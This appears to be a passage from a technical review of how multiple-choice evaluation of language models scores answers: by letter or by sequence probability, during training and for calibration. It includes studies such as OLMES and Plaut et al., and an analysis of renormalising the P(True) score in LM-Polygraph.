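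This is a good argument for reading probabilities, but not for first-token scoring. The experiment compares a direct measurement with a question, and both columns of the table contain probabilities, so it doesn't compare probabilities with written text. The question in the last row has two numbered options, and Hu and Levy scored it by comparing the probabilities of the numbers, which is first-token scoring. This was among the methods that did worse.

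In *My Answer is C*, Wang and colleagues read Hu and Levy's advice as applying to tasks that translate easily into a direct measurement, which tests of general knowledge and opinion surveys do not. A lettered question mixes prompting with direct measurement, since the model has to interpret a prompt but the evaluator reads a probability instead of the reply. The closest equivalent to a direct measurement for an MMLU question is sequence scoring with the options hidden, but those scores also depend on how common each answer's wording is. Wang and colleagues also doubt that sequence scoring is reliable for tuned models, but they did not test it.

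Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, studied which models' scores drop most when a test is harder to take. They took the idea of task demands from developmental psychology, where a child may fail a test of some ability because the question is confusing. In one of their puzzles, a chair and a coat cost $13 together and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The model can either write the coat's price or be scored on the probabilities it gives to the right answer ($1.50) and a tempting wrong one. They also repeated the comparison between measuring grammar and asking about it. Across four abilities, the more demanding method gave lower scores, and the gap was largest for models with fewer parameters and less training.

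Chance could explain part of such a gap on the puzzles, because a model that guesses between two prices is right half the time but will rarely write the right price by luck. The grammar tests are better evidence on this point, since both methods there involve a choice between two sentences.

### Models still in training

Developers test a model repeatedly during training, for example to decide which collection of text to train on next. At this stage it is a base model, often a small one, and its written answers aren't very informative. A one-billion-parameter model trained by Janeiro and colleagues chose the right option on 71.6% of easy science questions under sequence scoring, but wrote an answer that matched the reference on only 33.1%. Ranking options is easier than writing an answer, so knowledge missing from the written answers doesn't explain the whole gap. But ranking also takes only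 one forward pass per option and has no sampling noise, which matters to a developer comparing dozens of checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training).

First-token scoring is of little use early in training. *OLMES* tracks OLMo-7B-0424, an open base model with seven billion parameters, during training. First-token scores on MMLU stayed at chance until the model had been trained on about 400 billion tokens, while sequence scoring of the answer texts already showed progress. After that, first-token scores overtook sequence scores, which levelled off.

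Finished base models show the same division. On ARC-Challenge, the weakest eight of the 15 models in *OLMES* scored near chance by letter but above chance by text. Llama 3 70B, the strongest, scored 93.7% by letter and 69.0% by text. Model size alone doesn't determine when scoring by letter starts to work. StableLM2, with 1.6 billion parameters, did better by letter on five of ten datasets, while the much larger Falcon-7B did better by text on all ten. *OLMES* therefore prescribes running both methods and reporting the higher score.

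Two developers' reports found sequence scores more reliable than letter scores for measuring improvement early in training. In *IronLLM* (2026), which describes a family of small models, the sequence scores of two training runs formed smooth curves that were easy to tell apart, while the letter scores crossed repeatedly and stayed near 25%. *Arabic Stable LM* (2024) also found sequence scoring more reliable.

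Qian, Samuel and colleagues (2026) provide the most systematic evidence in *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* They ranked scoring methods using 26 existing models of two billion parameters, each trained on 100 billion tokens of Norwegian, Finnish, French or Spanish. In their definition, a good method gives scores that rise during training, are clearly above chance, and keep the models in a stable order from one checkpoint to the next. They compared pairs of set-ups that differed in a single choice and counted how often each choice did better, then repeated this with three models of seven to nine billion parameters.

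| Choice | Wins, 2-billion models | Wins, larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Format: option texts, options hidden | 76% | 61% |
| Format: option letters | 20% | 38% |
| Metric: probability of the correct answer | 93% | 63% |
| Metric: accuracy | 6% | 37% |

The small models were trained on a quarter of the text that OLMo needed before its letter scores began to rise, so it is unsurprising that the letter format did poorly with them. With the larger models, the letter format improved most in ranking stability. Qian and colleagues call the differences between small and large models suggestive, because they had only three larger models, trained on very different amounts of text. They could compare formats only in Finnish and Norwegian.

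Accuracy is a poor measure early in training because it hides gradual progress. If the probability of the correct option rises from 0.10 to 0.24 while a wrong option stays at 0.30, the model scores zero both times, even though the probability of the correct option has more than doubled. A metric based on the probability itself shows the change.

The choice of scoring method can determine which data a developer buys or collects. Qian and colleagues used two set-ups to score six Norwegian models trained on different corpora. The set-ups differed in several ways, including whether they used the answers' texts or letters. The two rankings were largely reversed (rank correlation −0.6), and the top corpus in one ranking came last in the other.

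Qian and colleagues acknowledge that a smooth and stable score can still be misleading. Janeiro and colleagues showed with English and Spanish models that sequence scores also depend on wording. Corpora differ in wording, so when a developer compares them, the corpus that produces the best score may simply be the one worded most like the test.

### How sure a model is

A single reply shows which answer a model chose, but not how certain it is. An evaluator can sample many replies and count the answers, or ask the model to state its confidence, but using the probability of the chosen letter takes less computation than repeated sampling. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, tested how well that probability indicates whether the answer is right in 14 chat models from 2023 and 2024.

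Plaut and colleagues asked models for a letter without an explanation, generated the reply with greedy decoding, and took the letter's probability at the point where it appeared in the reply. This avoids the usual mismatch because the scored letter is the one the model wrote, wherever it appears. The probabilities were too high in most models, and the calibration error was no smaller in the more accurate ones. Plaut and colleagues point out that an earlier, well-known finding of good calibration applied to base models.

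A badly calibrated probability can still separate right answers from wrong ones. If a model gave 0.9 to every right answer and 0.8 to every wrong one, the numbers would be wrong as probabilities but would identify every error. Plaut and colleagues measured this with the AUROC, a longer name for the AUC used in the forecasting experiment, on which 0.5 is chance. These are averages over five datasets and two prompts:

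| Model | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29.1% | 0.518 |
| Llama 2 7B | 40.6% | 0.573 |
| Llama 3 8B | 58.6% | 0.712 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 69.0% | 0.616 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.4% | 0.817 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.6% | 0.855 |

More accurate models generally had more informative probabilities (a correlation of 0.83 across the 14 models), though Mixtral was among the exceptions. The AUROC may be slightly too high for weak models, because Plaut and colleagues gave replies without a recognisable answer a probability of zero and marked them wrong. Most models nearly always used the right format, so this can't explain the results for the strong models.

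The probabilities were useful for deciding when a model should abstain. Plaut and colleagues set a threshold using 20 questions with known answers, and had the model abstain whenever its probability fell below that threshold. When wrong answers lost one or two points, this scored clearly better than answering every question. The result applies to models that answer at once, without reasoning first.

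### Labels the model would not write

Plaut and colleagues read the probability of a letter the model had written. The harder case is a label that has almost no probability at the scored position. Guo and colleagues studied such a case in LM-Polygraph, a software library for measuring models' uncertainty. The library's P(True) method first has a model answer a question. It then shows the model the question and its answer, asks whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False, and takes the probability that the reply starts with the token "True" as the model's confidence.

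Guo and colleagues ran this on three Qwen3 models, with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters and reasoning mode off. They used 500 questions from MMLU and 500 from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions without options. The models were about to write something other than "True" or "False", nearly always the label "(A" or "(B" on TriviaQA and usually an answer to the quoted question on MMLU. The median combined probability of "True" and "False" was at most 5.1 in 100 million on TriviaQA and 1.2 in 10 billion on MMLU.

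The table shows how well several scores separated the models' right answers from their wrong ones, as AUROC averaged over the three models.

| Score | TriviaQA | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "True" (the library's score) | 0.473 | 0.503 |
| "True" against "False", renormalised | 0.860 | 0.660 |
| "(A" against "(B", renormalised | 0.857 | 0.563 |
| "A" against "B" after the stem "The possible answer is (" | 0.868 | 0.632 |

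The library's score was useless on average, but renormalising the same two probabilities made it one of the best available. On TriviaQA, the renormalised score beat all 14 of the library's methods that need only one answer, the best of which reached 0.815. It also did as well as comparing the labels the models were about to write.

To see why, let $M$ be the mass of "True" and "False" together and $R$ the renormalised share of "True". With $z$ again standing for the number a model computes for a token before softmax,

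$$\log P(\text{True})=\log M+\log R,\qquad R=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(z(\text{True})-z(\text{False}))}}.$$

$R$ depends only on the difference between two of the model's numbers, so a strong preference for some other token shrinks $M$ but does not change $R$. Suppose $M$ is $10^{-10}$ and $R$ is 0.9 for a right answer, while $M$ is $10^{-8}$ and $R$ is 0.2 for a wrong answer. Renormalising ranks the right answer higher, but the library's score is more than twenty times higher for the wrong one because $M$ varies so much from question to question.

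Renormalising isn't always better, however. On TriviaQA the library's score was far below chance for the 4-billion model (0.185) but nearly as good as the renormalised one for the 14-billion model (0.839 against 0.852). With Llama 3 8B Instruct on MMLU, the library's score was better than the renormalised one (0.659 against 0.618), because $M$ tended to be larger when that model was right.

Other rankings among improbable labels also carry information. In tests by Cappelletti and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B ranked the right letter first on 97.1% of SciQ questions, although a label was its most likely first token on only 2.4% of them. Guo and colleagues scored Qwen3-4B on letters with an unwanted space, which the model would not have written. The tiny probabilities of these letters still reflected what the note contained, since the top-ranked letter was right on 97.5% of exam questions when the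 note stated the answer and on 41.7% when the note was about something else.

In the forecasting experiment, the option mass was just as negligible, but renormalising left the forecasts at chance, possibly because judging a quoted answer is close to answering the question, which the models were already doing, while predicting another reader's success is not. Guo and colleagues' experiments don't establish whether this is the reason. The amount of option mass also doesn't predict how good a ranking will be. On MMLU, the labels "(A" and "(B" had at least 700 times as much probability as "True" and "False" in the two smaller Qwen3 models, but their probabilities ranked the answers slightly less well.

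Low option mass therefore signals a possible problem but doesn't settle whether the score is useful. The evaluator still has to test whether the ranking among the options is meaningful, and the right test depends on the purpose of the score. To measure knowledge, the evaluator can check the ranking against an answer key. Accuracy well above chance is evidence of knowledge, but accuracy near chance may only mean that the model can't use the labels. To measure certainty, the evaluator should test whether higher scores go with right answers, and also check calibration if anyone will read the scores as probabilities. To predict what the model will write to a user, the evaluator has to compare the scores with the model's actual replies. An answer key can't show this, because the correct letter may rank first even when the model goes on to refuse.
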